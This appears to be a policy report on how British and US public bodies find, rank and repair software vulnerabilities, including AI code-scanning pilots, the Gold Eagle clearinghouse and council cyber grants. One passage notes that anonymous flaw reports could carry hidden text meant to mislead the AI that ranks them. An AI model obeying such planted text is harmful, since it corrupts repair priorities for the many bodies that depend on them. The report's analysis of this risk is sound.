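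As a model improves, human review becomes harder to justify by its average result, because reviewers have fewer mistakes to catch and more good advice to overrule by mistake. But the average counts every mistake equally, and catching one wrongly deferred flaw in a social-care system may outweigh several unnecessary repairs elsewhere.

A busy team will look mainly at the findings marked urgent, so it will catch flaws that a model has rated too high but is likely to miss those wrongly rated as minor. These are among the thousands of findings that the team has agreed to leave for later. Checking a random sample of the deferred findings would take much less time than checking them all. If 1% of 10,000 deferred findings were there by mistake, an analyst who properly examined 300 chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the mistakes.

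## Central scanning of British public bodies

Running a scanner and checking a model's advice both take staff, and a small council or an ambulance trust may have none to spare. In Britain, the Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds shared technology for the state, does part of this work for them. Its Vulnerability Monitoring Service (VMS) scans the websites, email systems and other internet-facing machines of about 6,000 public bodies. GDS tells each body what the scans found and how to fix it, but the body has to make the repairs itself.

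### How the service works

The Government Digital Service (GDS) monitors public bodies at two levels. According to its *Basic monitoring service*, it automatically checks every domain with a public-sector ending, such as gov.uk or nhs.uk. These checks are simple, such as looking up a domain's address or requesting a page from its web server. For the full service, a body fills in a form to authorise the scans. In its *Vulnerability Monitoring Service*, GDS tells bodies that sign up that it will contact them if there is a critical vulnerability. Since December 2025 they have also been able to look up their findings in MyNCSC, a website of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity authority.

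The fullest official account is the UK government's press release of 26 February 2026, *Government cuts cyber-attack fix times by 84% and launches new profession*. It says the service scans continuously with commercial and government-built tools and can detect about 1,000 types of weakness. The security blog CyberDesserts lists some of them, including administrators' login pages that anyone can reach, known flaws in products such as Microsoft Exchange, and leaked passwords. After an alert, the service tracks the weakness until the body has resolved it.

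GDS previously ran the service as Extended Monitoring, though the release presents it as new. It is unclear whether all 6,000 bodies get the full service or some get only the basic checks.

Neither the release nor the policy that governs the service mentions AI. Looking up an address, comparing a version number with a list and sending an alert are ordinary automation. Some of the commercial scanners may use machine learning internally, but the government's statements about the results do not depend on whether they do.

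The service nevertheless prioritises to some extent. GDS contacts a body about critical weaknesses, while less serious ones may wait until somebody checks MyNCSC. Neither the release nor the policy defines "critical", although the central definition may determine what gets repaired at a council with no security team.

The scans can also miss machines that GDS doesn't know about. In *Cyber and Domains Protection*, the UK government asks bodies to share their zone files, which list the names under each of their domains. A council that sends an incomplete list, or none, may have a forgotten website that nobody scans. CISA can likewise miss exposed machines that US agencies have not recorded.

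### Faster repairs

The government reported these results:

| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to repair domain-name weaknesses | 50 days | 8 days | down 84% |
| Median time to repair other weaknesses | 53 days | 32 days | down 40% |
| Backlog of critical domain-name weaknesses | not given | not given | down 75% |

Domain-name weaknesses are errors in the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns a website's name into the numerical address computers use. For example, if a council rents space on a cloud service for a public consultation, then cancels the contract but leaves the DNS record in place, somebody else may be able to rent the same space and put up a fake payment page under the council's real name. Deleting the record takes a few minutes once the right person knows about the problem.

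Many of the other weaknesses, such as an outdated email server, take longer to fix. The press release's headline figure of 84% for "cyber-attack fix times" applies only to domain-name weaknesses. Its summary also omits the word "domain" when describing the 75% cut in the backlog.

The service plausibly helped. When a repair is easy, an alert that names the faulty record and explains how to correct it removes most of the work, and repair times fell most for domain-name weaknesses. But there was no comparison group, so the figures can't show how much of the fall would have happened anyway. Bodies may have hired staff or changed suppliers during the same period.

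The mix of weaknesses may also have changed. Suppose that easy repairs take five days and hard ones take 50. If 40 of 100 repairs are easy, the median repair time is 50 days. If the scanners later find more easily repaired weaknesses, so that 60 of 100 repairs are easy, the median falls to five days although nobody is working faster. Reporting domain-name weaknesses separately reduces this problem, but both categories still contain easy and hard repairs.

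It is unclear from the release how GDS treats weaknesses that are still open when it calculates the median repair time. If bodies repaired 40 of 100 weaknesses in a median of eight days and ignored the other 60, a median based only on completed repairs would still be eight days.

It is also unclear what the "before" figures measure. The main text of the release says that a weakness could previously "go unnoticed for nearly 2 months", but the notes at the end say that the times run from the alert, when the weakness had already been detected. If the notes are right, the 50 days presumably come from an earlier stage of the same monitoring, and neither figure includes the time between a weakness appearing and being detected.

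The smaller backlog is weaker confirmation than it looks, because faster repairs shrink a backlog automatically. If new weaknesses arrive at a steady rate $\lambda$ and each stays open for an average time $W$, the number open at any moment is

$$L=\lambda W .$$

With ten new weaknesses a day and an average of 50 days to repair them, 500 are open at once. With an average of eight days, 80 are open, a fall of 84%. The reported fall of 75% is close to this, so the backlog figure may largely repeat the first result. (The formula uses the average, and the government published only medians.)

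The service also resolves about 400 confirmed weaknesses a month. Across 6,000 bodies, that is an average of one per body every 15 months. The number is small partly because the scanners check only internet-facing systems and miss old ones deep inside a network. Michael Brunton-Spall, deputy director of cyber services in the Government Cyber Unit, told the House of Lords National Resilience Committee in April that about 28% of government technology was outdated, or "legacy" (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026).

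Faster repair is only a means of preventing break-ins. The Record's *After years of government cyber trouble, UK turns to automated scanning* reports that officials did not disclose how often attackers had exploited the weaknesses, or whether the total number of weaknesses or break-ins had changed. A month earlier, the government had conceded that it could no longer expect to protect all its organisations against known threats by 2030.

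Eight days is also slow for a weakness that attackers are already using. In the BeyondTrust case, six groups were exploiting the flaw within seven days of disclosure. Under CISA's table, US agencies have three or 14 days to fix a known exploited flaw on an exposed machine, while half of the repairs in the VMS's "other" category take longer than 32 days. Most of those weaknesses are probably less urgent, but outsiders cannot check this without a breakdown by severity. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December the NCSC urged organisations to expose fewer machines to the internet and to patch within hours, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking test government researchers had built.

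GDS could answer several of these doubts from its own records. Bodies joined the full service at different times, so GDS could compare those already in it with similar bodies that were not, at least for the weaknesses that basic monitoring detects. It could also publish the share of all alerts, including those still open, that bodies resolved within seven, 30 and 90 days.

### Who must act on an alert

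The UK government's *Vulnerability Monitoring Service Authorisation Policy* uses "shall" for mandatory requirements and "should" for advice. It covers central departments and their arm's length bodies, which are public organisations that a department oversees but does not run day to day.

| Who | Duty | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Departments and arm's length bodies | Authorise scans of everything they have on the internet, and give GDS the information it needs | Mandatory |
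| The same bodies and wider public organisations | Name a contact to receive, review and act on findings | Advice |
| The same bodies and wider public organisations | Feed the findings into their existing process for managing vulnerabilities | Advice |
| Lead departments | Ensure that the bodies in their remit comply | Stated as their responsibility |
| Any body that does not comply | Manage the risk formally and tell GDS about a decision to opt out | Mandatory |

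The policy therefore requires bodies to let GDS look for weaknesses, but only advises them to act on the findings. It sets no repair deadline or penalty, and allows organisations to apply it in line with their "business objectives and priorities". It also advises lead departments to extend the requirement to other public organisations in their area, which would include hospitals or councils.

Suppose GDS alerts an agency to an exposed login page, but the message goes to somebody who has left. GDS can see that the weakness is still open and can send reminders. The agency has still met its two main duties under the policy, which are to authorise the scans and supply its list of domains. If it had refused the scans, it would have had to manage the risk formally and inform GDS, which is more paperwork than the policy requires when an agency ignores a finding.

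Other rules may fill part of the gap. The policy refers to a Cyber Standard with procedures that organisations must follow, and to the NCSC's assessment framework, which includes vulnerability management. Brunton-Spall acknowledged in evidence to the Lords that responsibility for cyber risk had been unclear across government. He said that the Government Cyber Action Plan of January 2026 was mandatory for government and would hold departments to account against targets and milestones.

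A member of the committee asked whether the chain of responsibility among ministers needed to be more specific. Brunton-Spall replied that all ministers were responsible for the cybersecurity of their department and sector. That constitutional doctrine is clear, but a minister is unlikely to have heard of a particular exposed login page. The person who could fix it may be a contractor several levels down. The accounting officer, the senior official who answers to Parliament for the department's money, is between the two. The VMS policy has no rule that somebody must sign for every critical alert still open after, say, 14 days. Such a rule would connect these people to a particular decision.

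### AI searches the government's code

The VMS tests systems from outside, over the internet. A separate trial in 2026 used AI to read the source code of departments' services. Much of this software is unique to one department, so a flaw in it usually has no CVE number, and therefore no EPSS score or KEV listing. The department has to judge the flaw's urgency in some other way.

In a written statement to Parliament on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), the minister for AI said that two pilots had used AI to "find and address" 1,352 vulnerabilities. The pilots covered 548 code repositories (collections of source code) in 18 departments. *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026) gives their name as Project Dromos. They became headline news on 1 December, when The i Paper published *The 1,300 security flaws lurking in Whitehall* (2026).

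Most of what is public about the method concerns the first pilot. In the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab*, the government team that ran it describes weekly in-person sessions over a month, with staff from nine organisations. They searched code that departments had already published, which they could send to AI companies with little extra security review. Each team built its own tools, and the case study describes three approaches:

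- One team passed each repository through six AI agents in turn. Each agent checked and challenged the previous one's work, and in one case an agent downgraded a finding after discovering that a backup mechanism was in place. A person then checked every line of the results and decided what to pass on.
- Another team began with four conventional scanning programs, which produced a ranked list. An AI model treated the list as leads and read the code for itself, further agents worked out how separate flaws could combine into one attack, and a last stage checked whether each finding was viable.
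- A third department wrote five reusable sets of instructions for Anthropic's Claude, based on an earlier audit of hundreds of its services, so that different staff would search in the same way.

The case study mentions Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 as examples of recent advances but does not list the models that the teams used. The organisers argue that the choice of model mattered less than the design of the process, since many leading models performed about equally well on narrow tasks. This is their judgement from a month of practical work, and the case study includes no comparison to support it. They say that research by the government's AI Security Institute (AISI) supports this view.

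The first pilot produced 407 findings. One was in the automation that a team used to build and release an important digital service. An outsider could post a specially written comment beneath a proposed code change, and the automation would copy part of the comment into a command and run it. The usual protection against unknown contributors did not apply because the comment, not the proposed change, triggered the automation. An attacker could have stolen the automation's access keys and perhaps altered the code. This is probably the flaw behind December's reports that an outsider could have run malicious code on an unnamed government service. A scan of the finished website would probably have missed it because the flaw was in how the team built the site.

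The AI usage fees for the month came to £13,000, or about £32 per finding. These figures exclude the time of the people who ran the tools, checked the results and made the repairs.

### How many were real, and how many were repaired?

The government has not published what share of the findings were false alarms. On the day of Narayan's statement, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) called the findings "potential" vulnerabilities, so the 1,352 may include some that nobody had fully confirmed. The case study warns that agents produce candidate findings far faster than people can validate them.

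A test by AISI suggests that false alarms could be common. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI engineers spent two weeks using several models to look for weaknesses in a copy of their own research platform. Having the models read the source code, the approach closest to the departmental pilots, produced the most reports rated "high" or "critical". An experienced engineer checked these reports and found that many of the weaknesses were less serious than the model had suggested or could not be exploited. Some were deliberate design choices, and others were already guarded against elsewhere in the code. This method was the easiest to start but took the most human time.

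The other two approaches let a model attack the running system, either alone or with a researcher approving each step. Both found a serious weakness that took five steps to exploit, and one model found it for less than £150. AISI concluded that the approaches with more human effort gave more conclusive results. But its engineers knew their own platform well, and a department that inherited its code from a contractor might find it harder to dismiss a false alarm.

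In the first pilot, departments used their existing procedures to decide which findings to validate and repair first. They patched critical and high-risk flaws that they judged to be exploitable. AI agents did some sorting and filtering beforehand, but the departments chose the final order. This left the decision to people who knew what each service did, but two departments could rate the same flaw differently.

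It is unclear how many flaws departments repaired. Narayan's phrase "find and address" could mean that they fixed all 1,352, but "address" might also cover flaws that another safeguard already blocked. According to the case study, some of the 407 were of this kind. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport repeated a more specific claim in December, that departments had fixed every critical flaw. Chapman notes that the government has published no breakdown by severity or department, so the number of critical flaws is unknown. Departments apparently set the ratings, so lowering a flaw from critical to high would also have removed it from the group that the government says is fully repaired. There is no evidence that any department did this, but an auditor would need the original ratings to rule it out.

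In October, Narayan also told the BBC that AI had found 500 previously unknown flaws in parts of the public sector (Stan, 2026, *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*). He may have been describing different work, but if he meant the same pilots, somebody already knew about most of the 1,352, and the main obstacle was fixing them.

The government also says it found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws. That is reassuring only to the extent that departments kept and searched records that would show an attack. Brunton-Spall told the Lords that the first two years of the government's own security assessments had found widespread weakness in basic controls, including protective monitoring, which organisations use to detect intruders.

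Nobody knows how many flaws the AI missed, but officials may be able to estimate this by comparing its results with another search. Lojo (2026), in *Researcher Finds 100-Plus Flaws in UK Government Code*, reported in November that an outside researcher had found more than 100 serious flaws. Officials could check how many of these were in repositories that the pilots had searched, and how many of those the pilots had also found. If, hypothetically, 50 were in searched repositories and the pilots had found 30 of them, the pilots' estimated detection rate would be 60%. The true rate would probably be lower, since both searches are likely to catch the most obvious flaws.

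A breakdown of the findings by severity, with the numbers confirmed, rejected, repaired and left open, would let Parliament see whether departments are keeping up with the AI, and would help attackers little if it named no systems. The organisers conclude that "Finding isn't the same as fixing", because every finding still has to join the department's ordinary queue for repairs. The second pilot extended the search to unpublished code, more departments and more models, and it produced 945 of the 1,352 findings if the published totals simply add up. According to Chapman, the government has set aside another £24 million to extend the programme, with a focus on higher-risk systems.

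### NERV and Cyber Shield

Two larger programmes would extend the search beyond government. Stan reports that in October 2026 the Treasury announced £70 million for a National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre, which will use AI to find weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. Another £60 million, including a £25 million fund for British AI and security companies, will go to the National Cyber Shield, which will use AI agents to protect critical infrastructure. The government will also explore a scheme for testing security agents under regulators' supervision.

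The government had announced the Shield in July. In *UK Announces AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” As Frontier Model Fears Escalate*, Asokan (2026) described it as a purpose-built system that would find flaws in old technology and coordinate repairs nationally. The NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology were to develop it.

"Coordinate" could mean that the Shield sends alerts and tracks them, as the VMS does, and leaves each owner to decide what to do. It could also mean that the Shield ranks repairs across the country and presses owners to follow the ranking, or that its agents change settings or isolate machines themselves. According to Stan, the Treasury did not say in its statement when the tools would come into use or how far they would act without human oversight. It is too early to know who will decide how to act on the tools' findings.

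The difference matters more for infrastructure than for websites. An agent that wrongly blocks a web page causes inconvenience, but one that restarts a water company's control system at the wrong moment could interrupt the supply. If an old system has no patch, the agent could only recommend isolating or replacing it. Galbraith (2026) argues in *UK’s £130M cybersecurity push faces a readiness problem* that the programmes' success depends on execution as well as technology.

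A national centre would have to rank organisations as well as flaws. If NERV found the same unpatched flaw at a hospital, a water company and a bank, its staff would have to decide whether to warn all three at once or start with the one where an attack would do most harm. Warning more people before a patch existed would make a leak more likely, but an owner who had not been warned would not know to disconnect the affected machine.

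## Gold Eagle: the US clearinghouse for flaws found with AI

The United States launched Gold Eagle, a national clearinghouse for software flaws, in July 2026. Britain's NERV Centre, which has a similar purpose, was still a plan that October. Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws from many finders, checks them, merges duplicates and passes them to people who can fix the flaws. The US government also wants it to rank the flaws, so that a bank, a water utility and a federal agency could work from the same priorities.

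### What the executive order required

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form the clearinghouse in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and CISA. The clearinghouse would stop participants from duplicating each other's scans, find and confirm flaws, and set priorities for repairing them and distributing patches. A separate clause required CISA to issue directives on protecting federal systems, and Directive 26-04 followed eight days later.

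AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and hospitals, take part voluntarily. The order gives the clearinghouse no power to require repairs.

On 14 July the White House (2026) announced that Gold Eagle had begun receiving and prioritising flaws. Treasury manages it, and CISA and the Defense Department contribute, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. The administration did not name the companies taking part, though Cybersecurity Dive noted that Anthropic had said it would join. WaterISAC, the water industry's centre for sharing security information, is also taking part and promised to pass useful findings on to its members in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026).

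### From report to repair

Officials have described a process with roughly five steps:

1. Someone reports a flaw. The main route has been the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a website that Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute hosts for CISA. It is open to anyone and accepts anonymous reports, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. Gold Eagle adds a channel for AI-generated reports in bulk, and officials also plan to search for flaws themselves with models such as Claude Mythos.
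2. Gold Eagle's software checks the reports and merges those that describe the same flaw.
3. Automation and AI analyse and rank the reports for CERT/CC, the institute's vulnerability coordination centre.
4. Reports that meet CISA's requirements open a case in VINCE, as Jamison (2026) explains in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. The finder, the software's maker and a coordinator can then work on a repair before the details become public.
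5. Confirmed information goes to software makers, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure.

Some of these steps were further along than others by September:

| Function | Latest public account |
|---|---|
| Taking in reports | Under way since July. CISA released software for handling them in bulk on 14 August |
| Checking reports and merging duplicates | Part of the August software |
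| Ranking reports for analysts | The institute said in August that AI "will" do this |
| Ranking repairs for operators | The White House said in July that this had begun |
| Sending results to operators | Officials were still building a secure system in July |

The last row comes from The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*, which reports that officials wanted to distribute information about flaws without risking a leak. A senior official told reporters that engineers from industry and government were helping to rank and fix the flaws, so people as well as AI apparently influence the ranking.

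How they decide that order is the least documented part of the scheme. Two weeks after the launch, the law firm K&L Gates pointed out in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) that the administration had issued no guidance on how it would set priorities. When CISA described the software in August, it mentioned taking in, validating and deduplicating reports, but not ranking repairs.

CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon* announced that CISA would open a successor to VINCE on 17 September and require all reports to CISA to go through it after 17 November. CISA would then manage its own cases directly on the new platform. Gold Eagle's reports will presumably go there too.

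### The case for a shared ranking

Suppose AI agents at three companies find the same flaw in an open-source program that thousands of public bodies use. Without coordination, the program's volunteer maintainers get three reports, perhaps worded differently, and have to work out that they describe the same flaw. Each company has also paid to find and confirm it. A clearinghouse could send the maintainers one confirmed report. Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards on handling vulnerabilities, told Cybersecurity Dive in August that this would have "real value if it is executed well".

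Combining the three reports can also show that three finders came across the flaw in the same week, which no company could know from its own report. An attacker could then probably find it too, which is a reason to repair it sooner. Government agencies can add what they know about which industries criminals and foreign states are targeting.

Telling the software's maker early matters because attackers can often exploit a flaw before a patch is available. The security company Mandiant said in March that patches arrived an average of seven days after attackers had a working exploit. A maker that knows which of 200 reports to address first could shorten that delay if it has the staff to write the patch.

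Small public bodies might gain the most, since they can't gather this evidence themselves. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, makes this argument about local governments in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. The clearinghouse could also tell bodies with outdated software about the patches that users sometimes write for versions the maker has abandoned. A council with the same version may otherwise never hear of them.

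### The experts' objections

Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was already doing the job well. At least three industry programmes coordinate the handling of flaws in open-source software: Akrites from the Linux Foundation, Athena from Chainguard, and Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat. Stamos would prefer to see CISA's lost staff and partnerships restored. Other experts doubted that Treasury had the expertise to lead. Treasury has a reason to be involved, because large banks were among the first users of Claude Mythos, but this does not clearly justify putting it in charge.

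Gold Eagle can also coordinate only the people who take part. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, expects most people who find flaws to keep contacting the software's maker first. He runs a rival programme, but later events support his prediction. In October Anthropic began sending unreviewed AI bug reports straight to open-source projects that opt in, according to *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026).

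Moussouris's main practical worry was that CERT/CC could not afford enough analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. In an overloaded queue, a low rank may mean that nobody ever reads the report. In an invented example where 100 reports arrive each day and analysts can handle 60, the backlog grows by 40 a day. Analysts never reach the lower-ranked reports as long as at least 60 higher-ranked ones arrive daily. Moving CISA's cases to the new platform may relieve CERT/CC, but it shifts the work to an agency that has itself lost many staff.

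Lorenc thinks the worry about checking reports is outdated, because organisations have become much better at separating real flaws from false ones. The reviews of Anthropic's findings support him on whether a flaw is real, but a ranking also depends on severity, which the model often rated too high.

Ranking flaws correctly does not ensure that they are repaired. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris notes that Anthropic's public dashboard showed only 97 repairs for nearly 1,600 valid reports. She also complains that Anthropic had not kept the dashboard current, so the true number may have been higher. Practitioners quoted by Muncaster (2026), in *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, argued that organisations installing patches have a similar problem, because a better list does not give them more engineers or more time to take a service offline.

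A database of unpatched flaws is also an attractive target. Moussouris asked why anyone would hack more than a thousand software projects when they could break into one database. Companies also have a legal reason to hesitate. A lawyer warned in Pape (2026), *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, that a bank's submissions could expose it to regulators or lawsuits. The main protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire on 30 September 2026. A White House official said in July that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress did not renew it. If the law lapsed, companies would need other protection, such as terms in the contracts governing their participation, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026).

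CISA's August announcement answered some of this. CISA said that Gold Eagle would supplement private efforts rather than replace them, and that the growing number of AI-discovered flaws required more tools than VINCE alone. It also said that it was helping to run the clearinghouse, which partly answers the objection to Treasury. These statements do not address the shortage of analysts or Moussouris's request that the government record repair rates and times now, so that people can later tell whether Gold Eagle has improved them.

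The government has continued to recruit for Gold Eagle. APTA Passenger Transport's *Critical Cybersecurity Updates for Transportation Stakeholders* (2026) reported on 9 September that federal transit officials were urging public transport agencies to look at it. But Gold Eagle's leadership may be unsettled. Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026) reported in late November that the White House was reorganising its cyber operations after a leadership shake-up. The cyber incident in that title, at Treasury's financial-crime bureau, has no known link to Gold Eagle.

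### Can one order suit a hospital and a bank?

Moussouris argues that no single patching order from a central body can always be right for a hospital, a bank and a federal agency. As evidence, she says that two and possibly three of the four criteria in Directive 26-04 are specific to each organisation. That count looks too high, since CISA supplies the answer for every criterion except exposure. But exposure alone is enough to support her conclusion. Some flaws have a three-day deadline on an exposed machine and a 60-day deadline on an internal one, so a clearinghouse that ranked such a flaw "urgent" would be wrong for an agency that has it only on internal machines.

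Gold Eagle can therefore rank flaws but not findings. It could usefully tell a hospital that attackers are likely to automate attacks on a particular flaw, but the hospital would have to work out which of its machines are exposed and how their failure would affect patients.

### Can one mistake mislead every recipient?

Suppose that 1,000 public bodies each assess a dangerous flaw for themselves, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly ranking it low. On average 100 will get it wrong, and the number will usually be between about 80 and 120. Now suppose they all follow a central ranking that is wrong only 5% of the time. The average falls to 50, but the number misled is always either none or all 1,000. In general, with $n$ bodies and a chance of error $p$, the average is $np$ in both cases, while the standard deviation is

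$$\sqrt{np(1-p)} \;\text{ for independent errors, and }\; n\sqrt{p(1-p)} \;\text{ for a shared one.}$$

The shared ranking gives better results on average, but its worst case is more severe. The average probably matters more for most flaws, but the worst case may matter more for a flaw that attackers can exploit automatically, because hospitals, councils and water utilities could all need the same few incident-response teams in the same week.

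This comparison exaggerates the change that Gold Eagle would make, since public bodies already rely on the same sources. For example, teams that work only from the top EPSS scores all miss the same flaws. Mistakes in a shared ranking can also be corrected quickly. If one utility sees an attack that uses a low-ranked flaw, the clearinghouse can move that flaw up the list for everyone.

Mistakes are harder to notice before a flaw is public, because there is usually no EPSS score or KEV listing to check Gold Eagle's ranking against. Few operators could act at this stage, because there is usually no patch. But if the software ranks a report too low, analysts may be late in telling the maker, which delays the patch for everyone who uses the program, including bodies unaware of Gold Eagle. Wrongly merging two similar flaws could also delay a patch, because the maker might repair one and believe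 that both were fixed. Since VINCE has accepted anonymous reports, an attacker could also submit one with hidden text intended to mislead the AI that ranks it.

This danger is smaller because some finders bypass Gold Eagle. If a researcher also reports a flaw directly to the maker, a mistake in the central queue causes no delay. The scheme's incomplete reach therefore makes its errors less harmful, though it also makes the scheme less effective at avoiding duplicate work.

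Operators may misjudge which flaws are most urgent for them if nobody checks the ranking against local facts. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* quotes CISA's advice to "automate prioritization wherever possible". A council that fed Gold Eagle's order straight into its patching software would save time, but nobody there would be able to notice that a low-ranked flaw was on its only public payment server.

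### Who answers for a flaw ranked low?

A city water utility could learn through WaterISAC that a flaw in its control software is low priority and postpone the patch for six months. In the fourth month, attackers could use the flaw to interrupt the water supply.

The utility would probably have to answer for postponing the repair, because Gold Eagle's ranking is advice and the decision was the utility's own. The executive order creates no right enforceable against the government or its officials, so neither the utility nor its customers could sue under it over a bad ranking. The 2015 law offers little help either. Wiley Rein's lawyers describe it as protecting organisations that share threat information, take defensive measures or monitor their networks, and leaving a flaw unrepaired is none of these.

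A federal agency would have even less excuse, because Directive 26-04 sets its deadlines and a low ranking from Gold Eagle does not extend them. Even if the table also allowed the agency to wait, its managers would have to explain why they had not acted sooner.

It is less clear who would answer for the ranking itself. Treasury manages Gold Eagle, CISA helps run it, Carnegie Mellon's institute supplied the platform, and engineers from unnamed companies help set priorities. The White House did not say in its announcement which official approves a ranking or reviews a mistaken one. Justin Beals, founder of the compliance firm Strike Graph, told Muncaster that successful programmes combine discovery with measurement and accountability for repairs, and that the White House had described only discovery.

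The clearinghouse could reasonably answer for facts about the flaw, such as whether attackers can automate its use, and the utility for facts about its own machines. That works only if each ranking comes with its date and reasons. Suppose Gold Eagle ranked the flaw low because control systems are normally cut off from the internet, but this utility's was connected. If the notice included that reason, the utility's engineers could have seen that the ranking did not apply to them. If it gave only the ranking, they would have had no warning, and investigators would struggle to tell whose mistake it was.

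## From ranking to budget: cyber grants for English councils

Gold Eagle and Britain's Vulnerability Monitoring Service tell public bodies about weaknesses but do not pay for repairs. In England, the Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government (MHCLG) has been paying councils since 2020 to make some of these repairs. Recovering from a cyberattack can be expensive for a small council. MHCLG's *Pre Discovery Capture Report Public Release 1* (2020) reports that Copeland Borough Council took two and a half years to recover from a cyberattack in 2017, at a cost of £2.5 million.

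Councils have received more than £28 million to fix serious weaknesses, according to MHCLG's *Local Digital Cyber*. The ministry does not break down that figure, but the largest known part is the £19.9 million it gave to 192 councils through the Cyber Support scheme between March 2021 and March 2023.

### How the ministry chose councils

Cyber Support followed ransomware attacks on Hackney council and on Redcar and Cleveland council. Ransomware locks an organisation's files so that criminals can demand payment. MHCLG surveyed councils about their defences against such attacks and says more than 90% replied.

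The fullest account of what happened next is MHCLG's *Local Digital programme* (2026), an independent evaluation by the firms PUBLIC and Daintta and the professional society Socitm. The survey covered topics such as backups, administrator accounts and operating systems. Officials weighted the answers, added facts about each council such as its population and strategic importance, and calculated a score, with a higher score meaning a higher risk.

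| Survey score | Councils selected | Councils not selected | Share selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 0 | 18 | 0% |
| 10–20 | 28 | 86 | 25% |
| 20–30 | 85 | 38 | 69% |
| 30–40 | 73 | 4 | 95% |
| 40–60 | 11 | 0 | 100% |

The score influenced the choice, but officials selected 28 councils that scored below 20 and passed over 42 that scored above 20. One reason was that they cared most about backups, which let a council restore its files without paying criminals. A council with good backups was less likely to get help, even if its total score was high. Officials also changed the weights during the process and gave population and council type about as much weight as some factors that matter more for security. One manager complained that the questions matched Redcar and Cleveland's weaknesses so closely that a council with different weaknesses did not qualify.

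The first of the five groups to get help had an average score of 27.1 and the last had 27.0, so the riskiest councils were not helped first either.

The score had even less influence on the size of the grant. MHCLG's *Appendix to the Local Digital programme evaluation* tests this for four of the five groups, and in each the score alone explains only 1% to 8% of the variation in grants. A weak link can be reasonable, because a very risky council may need only a cheap repair. Officials mainly considered the cost of replacing or moving a council's backup system. But early groups also got larger grants because the ministry was still working out how to share the money, a reason unrelated to risk or cost.

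The average grant was about £104,000. Among the fifth of councils with the lowest spending power, half took part and received an average of £74,000. In the top fifth, 64% took part and received an average of £126,000. Larger councils have more systems to repair, so this gap alone does not show that the ministry treated small councils unfairly.

### How councils and consultants agreed the repairs

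Consultants working for the ministry held technical workshops with each selected council, and together they wrote a Cyber Treatment Plan. The plan listed repairs in up to seven areas and rated the risk each repair would address as high, medium or low, based on likelihood and impact. Councils were supposed to finish repairs for high risks within six months, medium risks within nine and low risks within 12.

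Many councils took longer because they had too few staff, and the ministry stopped holding them strictly to the timetable. It concentrated on getting backups fixed and gave councils more freedom over the rest. Some councils spent part of the money outside their plans. One district council bought a three-year software licence instead of a one-year one because it knew there would be only one grant.

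People therefore made most of the decisions:

| Step | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Answering the survey | Council staff |
| Turning answers into a score | A formula, with weights that officials chose and revised |
| Selecting councils | Officials, using the score and advice from the NCSC |
| Listing and rating repairs | Council staff and consultants |
| Setting the grant | Officials, after the workshops |
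| Checking progress | Councils' own reports, quarterly meetings and automated network scans |

The scans were the main automated step. MHCLG's *Supporting local government to reduce cyber risk through targeted interventions* (2025) lists regular vulnerability scans and expert advice among the support councils received. The scans helped to monitor progress and could reveal new weaknesses. The ministry's accounts do not mention the use of AI to select councils or repairs.

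### The Cyber Assessment Framework

Cyber Support's survey was about malware and ransomware. The ministry has since moved to a broader assessment, the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF), which the NCSC developed for organisations of any kind. The CAF's four objectives are to manage risk, protect systems, detect attacks and limit the damage they do. The *Cyber Assessment Framework for Local Government Pilot Report* (2023), published when the ministry was called DLUHC, says a common framework would help the ministry "target support where it's needed most".

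Under MHCLG's *Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF) for local government*, a council identifies its essential services and the systems they depend on, assesses itself, gets an independent review and writes an improvement plan. In the first step, the council judges which systems matter most to residents, which CVSS and EPSS scores do not cover.

It also takes a lot of staff time. In a 2023 pilot, the ministry gave eight councils £750,000 each for digital and security work and required them to assess three critical systems. At one council, five people attended ten two-hour workshops, or 100 staff hours, to complete one of the four objectives. Only two councils assessed all three systems, and four did not finish assessing any.

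MHCLG's evaluation gives the eight councils an average score of 37%, with individual scores from 0% to 87%. Each score is the share of the framework's measures that a council had completed, but a zero might mean that the council had poor defences or had not filled in the form. A program that sorted councils by these scores would treat the two cases alike.

By early 2026, 90 councils had completed an assessment, according to MHCLG's *Our 2026 plans to strengthen cyber resilience in local government* (2026). Staff were still recording their answers in spreadsheets, which the ministry planned to replace with a web application.

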